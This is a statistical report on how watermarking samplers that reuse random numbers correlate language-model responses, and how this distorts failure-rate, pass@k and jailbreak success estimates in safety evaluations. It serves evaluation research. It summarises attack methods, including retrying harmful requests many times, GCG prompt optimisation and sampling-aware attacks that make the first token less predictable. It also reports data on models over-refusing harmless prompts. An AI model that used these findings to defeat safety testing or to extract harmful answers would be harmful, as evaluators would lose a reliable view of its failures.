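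Short answers are rarely long enough to repeat a phrase. Guo and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 600 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. With the watermark, all ten answers were identical for 99.9% of the questions, compared with 36% without it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, all ten responses were identical for only 8% of the problems, because longer texts repeat phrases more often. A one-sentence refusal is more like a short answer, so an evaluator who sends a harmful prompt 100 times to such a system may get the same refusal every time, apart from any differences caused by rounding.

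### Template funnels

Longer responses can differ in their reasoning and still reach the same decision. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to reason about a request and then finish with "My final decision is" followed by "approve" or "refuse". The reasoning may differ in all 100 responses, but if the closing phrase is at least four tokens long, every response has the same context just before the decision and so uses the same random numbers to choose it. Guo and colleagues call this kind of shared text a template funnel.

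In a simulation with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, each response began with 12 random tokens, continued with a fixed phrase and ended with a choice among three answers. The random choice of answer was seeded from the four tokens before it. A three-token phrase caused almost no extra agreement, because one of those four tokens still varied. With a four-token phrase, all the responses to a request gave the same answer.

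Real responses also share phrases that no template requires. Guo and colleagues varied the context length under vLLM's stricter setting, which also skips contexts that overlap the prompt. Even when only a one-token marker came before the answer, agreement rose by 44% of the maximum possible increase for two-token contexts, 28% for four and 9% for eight. Responses often state the answer in their reasoning, right after the same phrase. With eight-token contexts, a marker long enough to fill the context roughly doubled the effect. These figures suggest that how much Claude's watermark makes responses agree depends heavily on its context length, which is undisclosed.

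Adding a random string to each prompt does not remove a funnel, because the sampler's numbers do not depend on the prompt. The string can change the responses only by shifting the model's probabilities. When the answers had to be in JSON, a structured data format, the model gave ten identical responses to 99% of TriviaQA questions under the default watermark. With a random string in each prompt, it still did so for 42%, compared with 0% without a watermark.

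Responses can also agree when the model's probabilities at the decision differ. If the probabilities in two responses differ by a total variation distance d (the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other), shared random numbers make the responses agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). For example, if the reasoning in one response leads to "approve" with probability 50% and the reasoning in another leads to it with probability 60%, d is 0.1. Independent draws would agree half the time, while draws with shared random numbers agree at least about 82% of the time.

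### How often two responses agree

Guo and colleagues combine these effects in a formula for the probability that two responses give the same answer:

P(agree) = Σπ² + ρ_F κ_S (1 − Σπ²)

- **π** is the probability of each possible answer at the decision. Σπ², the sum of the squares of these probabilities, is the chance that two independent responses agree.
- **ρ_F** is the probability that the two responses have the same context at the decision and that this context has not occurred earlier in either response. If a template always comes before the answer, it is close to 1.
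- **κ_S** is the probability that two responses with the same context also use the same random numbers. It is 1 if there is one fixed key, and 1/L if each response uses a key drawn at random from L keys.

The formula adds the probabilities of agreement from two cases. With probability ρ_F κ_S, the responses share their random numbers and are certain to agree. Otherwise, they agree by chance with probability Σπ².

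TextSeal switches between two keys, which gives κ_S = λ² + (1 − λ)², where λ is the probability of using the second key. vLLM sets λ to 0.1 by default, so κ_S = 0.82. Suppose three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the template makes ρ_F equal to 1. Independent responses agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With TextSeal at the default λ, the probability of agreement is 0.38 + 0.82 × 0.62 ≈ 0.89. It is still 0.69 if the sampler uses both keys equally often. The simulation gave almost exactly the predicted values.

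Overall agreement can hide the effect when the behaviour is rare. In the refusal example, independent responses already agree 90.5% of the time, mostly because both refuse, and the two-key watermark raises this only to 98.3%. But if one response complies, the watermark raises the chance that another does too from 5% to about 83%. The product ρ_F κ_S is the correlation between samples, which determines how much information repeated responses add about a failure rate.

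The formula assumes that the answer is a single token and that every response has the same probabilities at the decision. If the reasoning has already settled the answer, the bound for differing probabilities is a better guide. The formula also assumes that shared random numbers always lead to the same token, which is false for tournament sampling. Guo and colleagues therefore measured SynthID-Text directly, on TriviaQA with five open models. It closed 44% of the gap between ordinary and complete agreement on average, while the fixed-key Gumbel-max watermark closed 85%. The remaining randomness in the tournament makes the responses agree less often, but they are still far from independent.

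### Random numbers shared across prompts

The proof by Guo and colleagues concerns several responses to one prompt, but its first step also applies across prompts. If the context contains only response tokens, every response starts from the same padding symbols, whatever the prompt. So as long as the key stays the same, the first token of every response uses the same random numbers.

Suppose an evaluator sends 300 different harmful requests once each, and every response starts with either the refusal token or the compliance token from the earlier example. If ξ is 0.60 for refusal and 0.99 for compliance, the model complies with every request for which the compliance token has a probability above about 1.9%, and it refuses the rest. If ξ for compliance is 0.90 instead, the threshold is about 17%. The key sets one threshold for the whole test, and over random keys this threshold is equally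 likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If compliance has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the model refuses all 300 requests under 99% of keys and complies with all 300 under the remaining 1%.

Real models have more than two ways to start a response, so the pattern will be less stark. But responses can keep sharing randomness past the first token. If responses to different prompts start with the same word, they also have the same context at the second token. Stock phrases later in the text make the contexts match again, just as templates do for a single prompt.

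In the version of SynthID-Text that Dathathri and colleagues describe, the context for the first token is the last four tokens of the prompt, so prompts that end differently lead to different scores for the first token. However, chat software usually adds fixed markers after the user's message to open the model's turn. If those markers fill all four positions, the first token has the same scores for every prompt here too.

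A sampler could instead compute its pseudorandom numbers from the whole prompt and everything written so far. Changing one word of the prompt would then change the numbers at every step, and responses that had diverged would not converge again at a template. But repeating the exact prompt with Gumbel-max sampling would give the same response every time, whatever its length. The hashed text grows with every token, so no context would repeat within a response and trigger the switch to true randomness.

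| Numbers computed from the key and | Same prompt sent again | First token, different prompts | After a shared four-token phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| last four response tokens | same numbers until a context repeats | same | same |
| last four tokens, including the prompt's | same numbers until a context repeats | same if the prompts end alike | same |
| whole prompt and response so far | same numbers throughout | different | different if any earlier word differs |

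Watermarks use short contexts so that a detector can work without the prompt, which, as Kuditipudi and colleagues point out, people often leave out when they publish a response. Short contexts also help the watermark survive edits. With a four-token context, changing one word disturbs the watermark at only about five positions, whereas hashing all the preceding text would lose it everywhere after the change.

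## What correlated samples do to a failure rate and to pass@k

Correlation between samples leaves an estimated failure rate correct on average but makes it less precise. It changes pass@k itself, because pass@k depends on whether failures are spread over many sets of k responses or bunched in a few.

### The variance of a failure rate

Suppose an evaluator sends one prompt n times and scores each response 1 if it shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the estimated failure rate is the average score. Sharing a key across the responses does not change the mean if the watermark is weakly distortion-free in the sense of Wu and colleagues, meaning that a single response, averaged over keys, has the same distribution as it would without the watermark.

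The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are n variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between two scores. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent responses. The bracket is the design effect, which Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, such as households. Guo and colleagues derive the same factor for responses that share a watermark key, where ρ is the product ρ_F κ_S from the previous section.

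Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise estimate. For 1,000 responses with a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the effective sample size is about 91. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), which is a factor of 3.3 in this example. With a failure probability of 5%, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

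When responses are correlated, collecting more of them soon adds little information. The effective sample size is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between responses. It grows with n but never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.01, a million responses give an effective sample size just under 100. For vLLM's two-key watermark, the correlation is 0.82 when a template fixes the context, so the limit is 1.22.

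Correlations this high also occur in practice for other reasons. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined models that classified the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, doubling the ratings to twenty would raise the effective sample size only from 1.116 to 1.123.

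### Why one run does not reveal the problem

Let Q be the failure rate for this prompt under the key in use. Given the key, the responses are independent and each fails with probability Q. Over all keys, Q averages p, and the correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between keys:

ρ = Var(Q) / [p(1 − p)]

If each key gives only one possible response, Q is always 0 or 1 and ρ is 1. If the key makes no difference, Q always equals p and ρ is 0.

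A large run under one key measures Q accurately, but Q may be far from p. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, Q has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, and collecting more responses under the same key does not reduce it. The usual standard error, computed from the share of failures and n, reflects only the uncertainty about Q. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling responses from the transcript, has the same limitation because all those responses come from one key. An evaluator could therefore report 0.2% with a narrow interval when the average over keys is 1%.

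The value of ρ also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the target is the failure rate on a single prompt, responses generated with fresh randomness are independent by definition. But if the target is the average failure rate over a population of prompts, responses to the same prompt are correlated even with fresh randomness, because some prompts cause failures more often than others. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts therefore give a less precise estimate of that average than one response to each of 1,000 prompts.

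*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to a system card that reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts. With prompts as the independent units, the 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. The developer sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures only by prompt. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced 4 to 20 bad responses. The failure rate per response, which matters more to users, would then be between 0.24% and 1.2%.

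Correlated judgements can cause a similar loss. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine language models from seven families as judges and found that they were worth about two independent votes. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. All nine ran at temperature 0, so shared random numbers cannot explain this, and fixing the sampler would not remove this kind of correlation.

### Why a shared key lowers pass@k

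Under a key with failure rate Q, at least one of k responses fails with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^k. Averaged over keys, the chance of seeing a failure is

1 − E[(1 − Q)^k]

where E stands for the average over keys. Independent responses would give 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The function (1 − q)^k is convex in q, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average q. This gives E[(1 − Q)^k] ≥ (1 − p)^k, so sharing a key can lower pass@k but cannot raise it.

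For example, suppose a prompt never produces a failure under half of the keys and produces one 2% of the time under the other half. The average failure probability is 1%, so 100 responses contain one failure on average, as they would with fresh randomness. But all the failures occur under half of the keys, where 100 responses contain two on average. Pass@100 counts only whether there is at least one failure, so further failures under the same key don't raise it. It is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100) ≈ 0.43, compared with 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63 for independent responses.

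Real failure rates will vary more gradually from key to key. A common model for this is the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters follow from p and ρ:

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. Under about two thirds of keys, the failure rate is then below 0.1%, while under about one key in forty it is above 10%. The chance that all k responses are harmless is a product of k fractions:

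E[(1 − Q)^k] = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

For k = 100, the product is about 0.79, so pass@100 is about 0.21, compared with 0.63 under the formula for independent samples. An evaluator who sends the prompt 100 times under one random key is about a third as likely to see a failure as that formula predicts.

### The correlation alone does not determine pass@k

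The choice of the beta distribution matters when k is greater than 2. For k = 2, the chance of at least one failure is exactly 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p), so it depends only on the mean p and the correlation ρ. For larger k, it depends on the whole distribution of Q, which the mean and correlation don't determine.

With the same mean of 1% and correlation of 0.1, pass@100 can range from about 0.09 to 0.60, depending on how the failure rate varies across keys. It is lowest when about 9.2% of keys have a failure rate of 10.9% and the rest never produce a failure. It is highest, and close to the independent value, when about one key in a thousand makes every response fail and the failure rate is 0.9% under all the others.

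Replacing k with the effective sample size is therefore the wrong way to correct pass@k. For 100 responses with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 9.2, and 1 − 0.99^9.2 is about 0.088, slightly below the lowest possible value. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls using the effective sample size in a binomial calculation a "first-order heuristic" and recommends the beta model instead. The beta model is better because it describes the whole distribution, but it is still an assumption about how failure rates vary between keys.

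The refusal example from the previous section shows how much the sampler's design matters. The model complies with probability 5%, the first token decides whether it complies, and the context at that token is the same for every response. The sampling rule determines the failure rate Q under each key, so no beta model is needed.

| Sampler | Correlation ρ | Effective size of 100 responses | Pass@10 |
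|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh randomness | 0 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Tournament with one layer | 0.024 | 30 | 0.37 |
| Gumbel-max, two keys (vLLM's default mix) | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Gumbel-max, one key | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

With a single tournament layer, the effective sample size falls by 70%, but pass@10 hardly changes. A small correlation adds up over the many pairs among 100 responses, but a set of ten has too few pairs for it to matter much. A tournament with the usual 30 layers should behave more like the last two rows. The two-key watermark does little better than the one-key watermark.

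### What the standard estimator estimates

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the standard estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), as an alternative to putting the observed failure rate p̂ into 1 − (1 − p̂)^k. That shortcut is too low on average, again because of Jensen's inequality, since p̂ varies around p by chance. With 100 independent responses, p = 1% and k = 100, the shortcut averages 0.47, while the true value is 0.63. The standard estimator is unbiased when the responses are independent.

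For each transcript, the formula gives the share of possible sets of k responses that contain at least one failure. If one of four responses failed, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.5.

This share is still meaningful when the responses are exchangeable but not independent, meaning that their order carries no information. Every set of k responses then has the same chance of containing a failure, which is 1 − E[(1 − Q)^k] if they share a key. The estimator equals this chance on average over many keys, which is 0.21 in the beta example. But each run uses only one key, so the evaluator gets an estimate of 1 − (1 − Q)^k for that key. For two thirds of keys this value is below 0.1, and for a few it is close to 1.

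Whether 0.21 or 0.63 is the right answer depends on how people will use the model. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) used the estimator for PlanSearch, a method that plans in natural language before it writes programs. The samples from one run of PlanSearch are not independent, so the estimator is biased in theory, although according to an appendix the effect should be small. People who use PlanSearch also get dependent samples, so it makes sense to report the chance that a set of them contains a success. A safety evaluator may instead need the chance that at least one of 100 users with independent random numbers would encounter a failure, and the transcript of a single-key run does not contain enough information to calculate that.

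A worse error is to count parts of one response as separate responses. *Beyond Pass@k* describes benchmarks for coding agents that compute pass@k with n as the number of unit tests run on one program and c as the number it passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although neither program works. In a simulated benchmark with eight separate runs per task, this method gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while counting only complete successes gave 0.00 to 0.12.

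This error is in the opposite direction from the one with shared keys. The method counts successes that never happened, because passing a test is not the same as solving the task. A safety evaluator would make the same mistake by treating the steps of one agent run as independent attempts. If an agent needs five forbidden steps to cause harm and takes only two of them, the run contains no harmful outcome, however many steps the evaluator enters into the formula.

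### Averaging over prompts

Jensen's inequality also applies across prompts, even with fresh randomness. Evaluators should therefore compute pass@k for each prompt and then average the results, instead of putting the average failure rate into the formula.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gives an example with two sets of three problems. A model solves the problems in the first set with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and those in the second with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, it solves on average 53% of the first set and 13% of the second. With 20 attempts, it solves 67% of the first and 84% of the second. Extra attempts barely help with the problem the model almost never solves, but they help a lot with those it solves 5% or 10% of the time. If the two sets were instead two models' chances of responding harmfully to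 three prompts, the second model would look safer in a single-response test but be more dangerous to release to people who keep trying.

This pattern explains why high-randomness settings raised the best-of-49 attack success rate in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The success rate for single responses stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

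Pass@k should reflect variation between prompts, which is a property of the model. Variation between keys comes from the sampler and would disappear with fresh randomness. A run under one key mixes the two, so a prompt with no failures may be safe or may only have had a favourable key.

### Measured losses under a fixed key

Guo and colleagues measured the effect on pass@10 for five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested 26 combinations of model and task, using school mathematics, competition mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with answers in plain text or JSON. For each question, they drew ten responses at temperature 1 and checked whether at least one was correct.

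With a fixed-key Gumbel-max watermark, pass@10 fell in all 26 combinations, by 8.2 percentage points on average. It fell by 1.6 to 6.9 points on the mathematics tasks and by 8.6 to 21.9 points on the general-knowledge tasks, whose answers are shorter and more often identical. The largest drop was for Olmo-3-7B answering general-knowledge questions in JSON. SynthID-Text also lowered pass@10 in every combination, by 4.4 points on average and by up to 11.9.

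The study also tested Gumbel-max sampling with a different key for each of the ten responses, and pass@10 did not change on average. When each response used a random key from a pool of 16, some responses shared a key by chance, and pass@10 fell by an average of 0.6 points. The losses therefore came from reusing the key rather than from the watermark itself.

These tests counted correct answers, but the same mathematics applies to harmful ones. The relative loss could be greater in a safety evaluation, because harmful behaviour is usually rare. A benchmark includes many questions that a model nearly always or never gets right, and for those the key makes little difference to pass@10. If a response has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, ten independent responses have about a 1% chance of including a harmful one. Ten identical responses have only a 0.1% chance, which is about a tenth as high but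 less than one percentage point lower.

### Negative correlation

Responses can also be negatively correlated, so that a failure in one makes failures in the others less likely. The design effect is then below 1, and the failure rate is more precise than with independent responses. Pass@k comes out too high instead of too low. The argument from Jensen's inequality no longer applies, because a failure rate that varies between keys can't produce negative correlation.

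The sampler from the start of the report picks "Sure" if a random number falls between 0.99 and 1. Suppose an evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal parts and draws the first random number of each response from a different part. Exactly one of the 100 responses then starts with "Sure". If responses are harmful exactly when they start with "Sure", the estimated failure rate is 1% every time. But the chance of seeing at least one failure is 100%, compared with 63% for 100 independent responses.

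Removing duplicates has a similar effect. Suppose a model has only two possible responses, a refusal with probability 99% and a harmful answer with probability 1%. An evaluator who keeps sampling until there are two different responses will always get the harmful one. Two independent responses would include it only 2% of the time. Prompting a model to make each new answer different from the last can cause the same problem. Such prompting is useful for finding failures, but the share of failures it finds does not estimate pass@k for ordinary users.

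### One thousand prompts and one random number

Most evaluations use many prompts, but this does not average out the effect of the key if the prompts share random numbers. Prompts share random numbers at the first token when the sampler's context contains only response tokens.

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 different harmful prompts once each, and the model has a 5% chance of opening its response to each with a compliant word. If each response is sampled with fresh randomness, the number of compliant openings averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7. In almost every run, the number falls between 30 and 70.

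With one shared set of random numbers, every prompt gets the same outcome. The number of compliant openings is 1,000 with probability 5% and 0 with probability 95%. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218. The correlation is 1, the design effect is 1,000, and the effective sample size is 1. In 19 runs out of 20, the evaluator would see no compliant openings and might conclude that the model is very safe.

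Real prompts differ in their probability of compliance. Suppose instead that the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, and that each response must start with either a refusal or a compliant word. Gumbel-max sampling sets one threshold for the whole test. Under 90% of keys, that threshold is above 10%, so no prompt gets a compliant opening. Under the remaining 10%, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 prompts get one. The average is again 50, and the standard deviation is still about 176.

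The effect is weaker if the choice between complying and refusing comes later in the response. Suppose the 1,000 responses begin with ten stock phrases, 100 responses for each, and that choice comes right after the phrase. Each phrase is a different context, so it has its own random numbers. The standard deviation is then about 69, and the effective sample size is 10, the number of phrases. Adding another 1,000 prompts that lead to the same ten phrases would not increase the effective sample size.

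Shared random numbers can also create a false difference between two versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests a model on the 1,000 prompts with equal probabilities, makes a change that has no effect on safety, and repeats the test after the provider has switched to a new key. There is a 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% chance that one key leads to refusal and the other to compliance, so that the rate of compliant openings appears to go from 0% to 100% or from 100% to 0%. An ordinary significance test assumes that the 1,000 results are independent, so it would wrongly show strong evidence that the change had made the model much safer or much less safe.

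## Red-teaming by repeated attempts

Someone who wants a harmful answer from a model can ask again after a refusal, and red teams do the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is a share of requests, not of attacks. A request with 50 responses counts as a success whether one or all 50 of them are harmful.

### One attempt and the best of many

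The one-attempt rate is the chance that a single response is harmful, averaged over the requests in the test. The best-of-k rate is the chance that at least one of k responses is harmful, which is pass@k with harm counted as success. Comparing one attack's best-of-k rate with another's one-attempt rate does not show which attack is stronger.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a 2023 example in which an attack that varies the decoding settings had an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B, while GCG, which searches by computer for a more effective prompt, had 31%. The first attack drew 392 responses per request, eight from each of 49 settings, and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, whereas GCG drew only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful.

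The paper's test described earlier drew 49 responses from each setting, which separated the effect of retrying from that of the settings. More randomness raised the best-of-49 rate but not the one-attempt rate. To see how, suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the others never do. Both rates are then 20%. If each attempt at every request instead has a 20% chance of success, the one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. In the test, more randomness moved the requests part of the way from the first pattern towards the second.

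Retrying can therefore account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 tries per request but sent the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded. When *Comparison requires valid measurement* gave them 50 tries at temperature 2, 83% succeeded. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful (one was about how adult websites charge for subscriptions), so the 83% is not a measure of danger. The result is still a reason to give the unmodified request as many tries as the jailbreak.

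Changing the number of tries per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B. An attack that wraps the request in a story succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five responses per request, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

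### What a single response misses

Many automated attacks use nearly all their computation to improve the prompt, then test it with one greedy response. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues took the prompts from five such attacks on four open models and sampled many responses to each at temperature 0.7. They used 100 harmful requests and counted a harm score above 0.5, on a judge's scale of 0 to 1, as a success. With the same amount of computation, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. One step of prompt improvement takes as much computation as generating 35 to 392 responses, so an attacker can often gain more by sampling more responses to the same prompt.

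The success rates for GCG after 250 steps show how much a single response can miss:

| Model | One response | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when tested with one response, but less safe with 50. The model with extra safety training looks almost as safe as the one with Circuit Breakers until the attacker gets more tries.

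Beyer and colleagues also sent Llama 3.1 8B the unmodified requests. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 46% of the requests when sampled 50 times per request, and to 65% when sampled 1,000 times. The success rate peaked near temperature 1 and fell sharply at higher temperatures, where the text became incoherent.

The attacks worked mainly by preventing refusals. GCG, for example, made refusals rarer but hardly changed how harmful the other responses were. The first token seems to matter a great deal. Prompts optimised only to make it less predictable succeeded on 29% of requests with one response per request and on 84% with 50. With context-seeded sampling, separate responses are also most likely to share random numbers at the first token.

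Evaluators who sample only one response can also misclassify a prompt when nobody is attacking the model. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all receive the same label.

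Some of these changes would have happened without sampling. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, the label changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, probably because of rounding. At temperature 1, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%. These figures include changes from a refusal to a partial answer, so they are not the share of prompts that produced harmful help. On Llama 3.1 8B, the changes were concentrated in borderline cases. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, and for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

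Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, because a single response matched the verdict from the full set only 92.4% of the time, while three matched it more than 97% of the time. Three responses work well for learning what a model usually does with a prompt, but they are too few for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of responses, three independent responses have a 3% chance of including it, and 20 have only an 18% chance.

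The study used the same five seeds, 42 to 46, for every prompt. If the software set the seed once at the start of each run, different prompts still received different random numbers. But if it sent the seed with each request, the generator restarted every time, and all 876 prompts shared the same five sequences of random numbers. The estimated share of prompts with changing labels would then still be right on average, but its confidence interval would be too narrow because the calculation treats the prompts as independent.

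### How far the judge changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without changing the wording, at temperature 0.8. With one response per request, three automated judges had all found a success rate of 0%. With 100 responses, the rate depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no listed refusal phrase) | 100% |
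| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B following written scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, including incoherent text that contains words from the request. The manual review had no fixed criteria, so 42% is a rough figure. However, it is fairly close to the strictest automated judge's figure, which suggests that asking again produced harmful answers to a large share of the requests.

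Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. If all 100 responses are identical, a consistent judge gives them all the same verdict, and the chance of a false alarm stays at 1%. An evaluation that reuses random numbers can therefore report a lower success rate because it produces fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer real failures.

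The settings listed for this experiment include "seed = 0". If the software had reset the generator to that seed before each request, the 100 responses would have been the same apart from rounding effects, and the success rate would have stayed near 0%. The large increase suggests that the responses varied and that the software did not reset the generator each time. An evaluator who relied on the settings alone could have wrongly concluded that the responses were essentially the same. Counting the distinct responses would show whether they varied.

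### When a retry is not a new attempt

Resending a prompt gives the attacker a new draw if the sampler uses fresh randomness, but a Gumbel-max watermark with one key produces the same text each time until a context repeats. If the model has already refused or complied by that point, the best-of-k success rate is no higher than the one-attempt rate, however large k is. If Llama 2 had used such a sampler in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the success rate after 100 tries might have been near 0% instead of 50%.

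Other watermarks allow some variation between retries. The tournament in SynthID-Text keeps some true randomness, so a retry can produce a different answer, though less often than with fresh randomness. The second key that Sander and colleagues add to restore diversity allows at most two different outcomes for the first token. Suppose the model complies with probability 5% and the first token decides whether it does. The probability of at least one compliant response in 100 tries would be 99.4% with fresh randomness, but at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, with two keys.

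An attacker can also change the wording. If the sampler computes its random numbers from the whole prompt, each new wording gives a new draw. If it uses only a short context, the first token can get the same random numbers whatever the wording, as explained earlier.

Rewording can still work in that case, because it changes the model's probabilities. In the earlier example with two possible first tokens, the model complies whenever its probability of compliance exceeds the threshold set by the key. An attacker who tries several wordings therefore succeeds if the highest of their compliance probabilities exceeds the threshold. Over random keys, the chance of success equals that highest probability.

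For example, if ten wordings each have a 1% probability of compliance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 9.6% with independent draws but only 1% with a shared threshold. If one of the ten has a 5% probability instead, these figures rise to 13.2% and 5%. With a shared threshold, trying another wording therefore helps only if it is more likely to succeed than every wording already tried. The loss will often be smaller in practice, because real responses have more than two possible openings, and responses that begin differently usually have different contexts from then on and so different random numbers.

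### When testing and deployment use different randomness

A developer may test a model with fresh randomness and then release it with a watermark. Conversely, an outside team may test a watermarked product while the same model runs elsewhere without the watermark. The table shows whether the measured best-of-k rate, averaged over keys, is too low, too high or right for the deployed system. It assumes Gumbel-max sampling with one key, a refusal decision early in the response, and an evaluator who retries the way the attacker does, either with the same prompt or with new wordings.

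| | Deployed with fresh randomness | Deployed with a fixed key |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluated with fresh randomness** | Same prompt: right. Reworded: right. | Same prompt: too high. Reworded: right if the numbers depend on the whole prompt, too high if they depend only on the response. |
| **Evaluated with a fixed key** | Same prompt: too low. Reworded: right if the numbers depend on the whole prompt, too low if they depend only on the response. | Same prompt and reworded: right if both use the same key. With different keys, right on average, but one run can be far off. |

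The most dangerous combination is to evaluate a model with a fixed key and deploy it with fresh randomness. A red team could mistake identical refusals for resistance to repeated attempts, but users would get a new sample on each attempt.

If the deployed system uses a fixed key, evaluation with fresh randomness overestimates how often attackers succeed by retrying under that key. It doesn't do so for attackers who wait for a new key before each retry, because they get new random numbers every time. A fixed key also makes successful prompts easier to share. Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic systems hide rare dangerous responses but make an exploit reliably reproducible once someone has found it. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time with fresh randomness will usually fail for the next person who tries it, whereas a prompt that has worked once under a fixed key can work for everyone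 with the same key until the key changes.

A red team that uses the deployment key can search directly for prompts that fail under that key. The results help fix current failures but may not hold under the next key.

### Does a distortion-free watermark change refusals?

So far, the watermark has changed how responses vary together without changing the average failure rate. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) report that watermarks, even distortion-free ones, also change how often models refuse. They tested a green-red list watermark and a Gumbel-max watermark at temperature 1, using 3,819 harmful requests and 680 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

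The effects differed between models. Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless prompts rose by 14.2% with the green-red list and by 43.5% with Gumbel-max sampling. Qwen2-7B's refusals of harmless prompts fell by 7.0% and 9.1% respectively, and its unsafe responses rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B hardly changed on harmless prompts but gave more unsafe responses to harmful ones.

A green-red list watermark should change the average, because it raises the probabilities of favoured tokens. In one of the study's settings, a quarter of tokens are green, and the watermark multiplies their odds against red tokens by e², or about 7.4. Suppose compliance has probability 5% and refusal 95%. Compliance rises to 28% if only the compliance token is green, and falls to 0.7% if only the refusal token is green. Averaged over keys, compliance becomes 8.5%, so this watermark has a real effect on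 the failure rate, although under any one key it can raise or lower that rate.

Gumbel-max sampling should leave the average refusal rate unchanged. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the watermark restricts the randomness of sampling and so changes the path each response takes. This is true for any single key, but over many keys, any increases and decreases in refusals cancel out.

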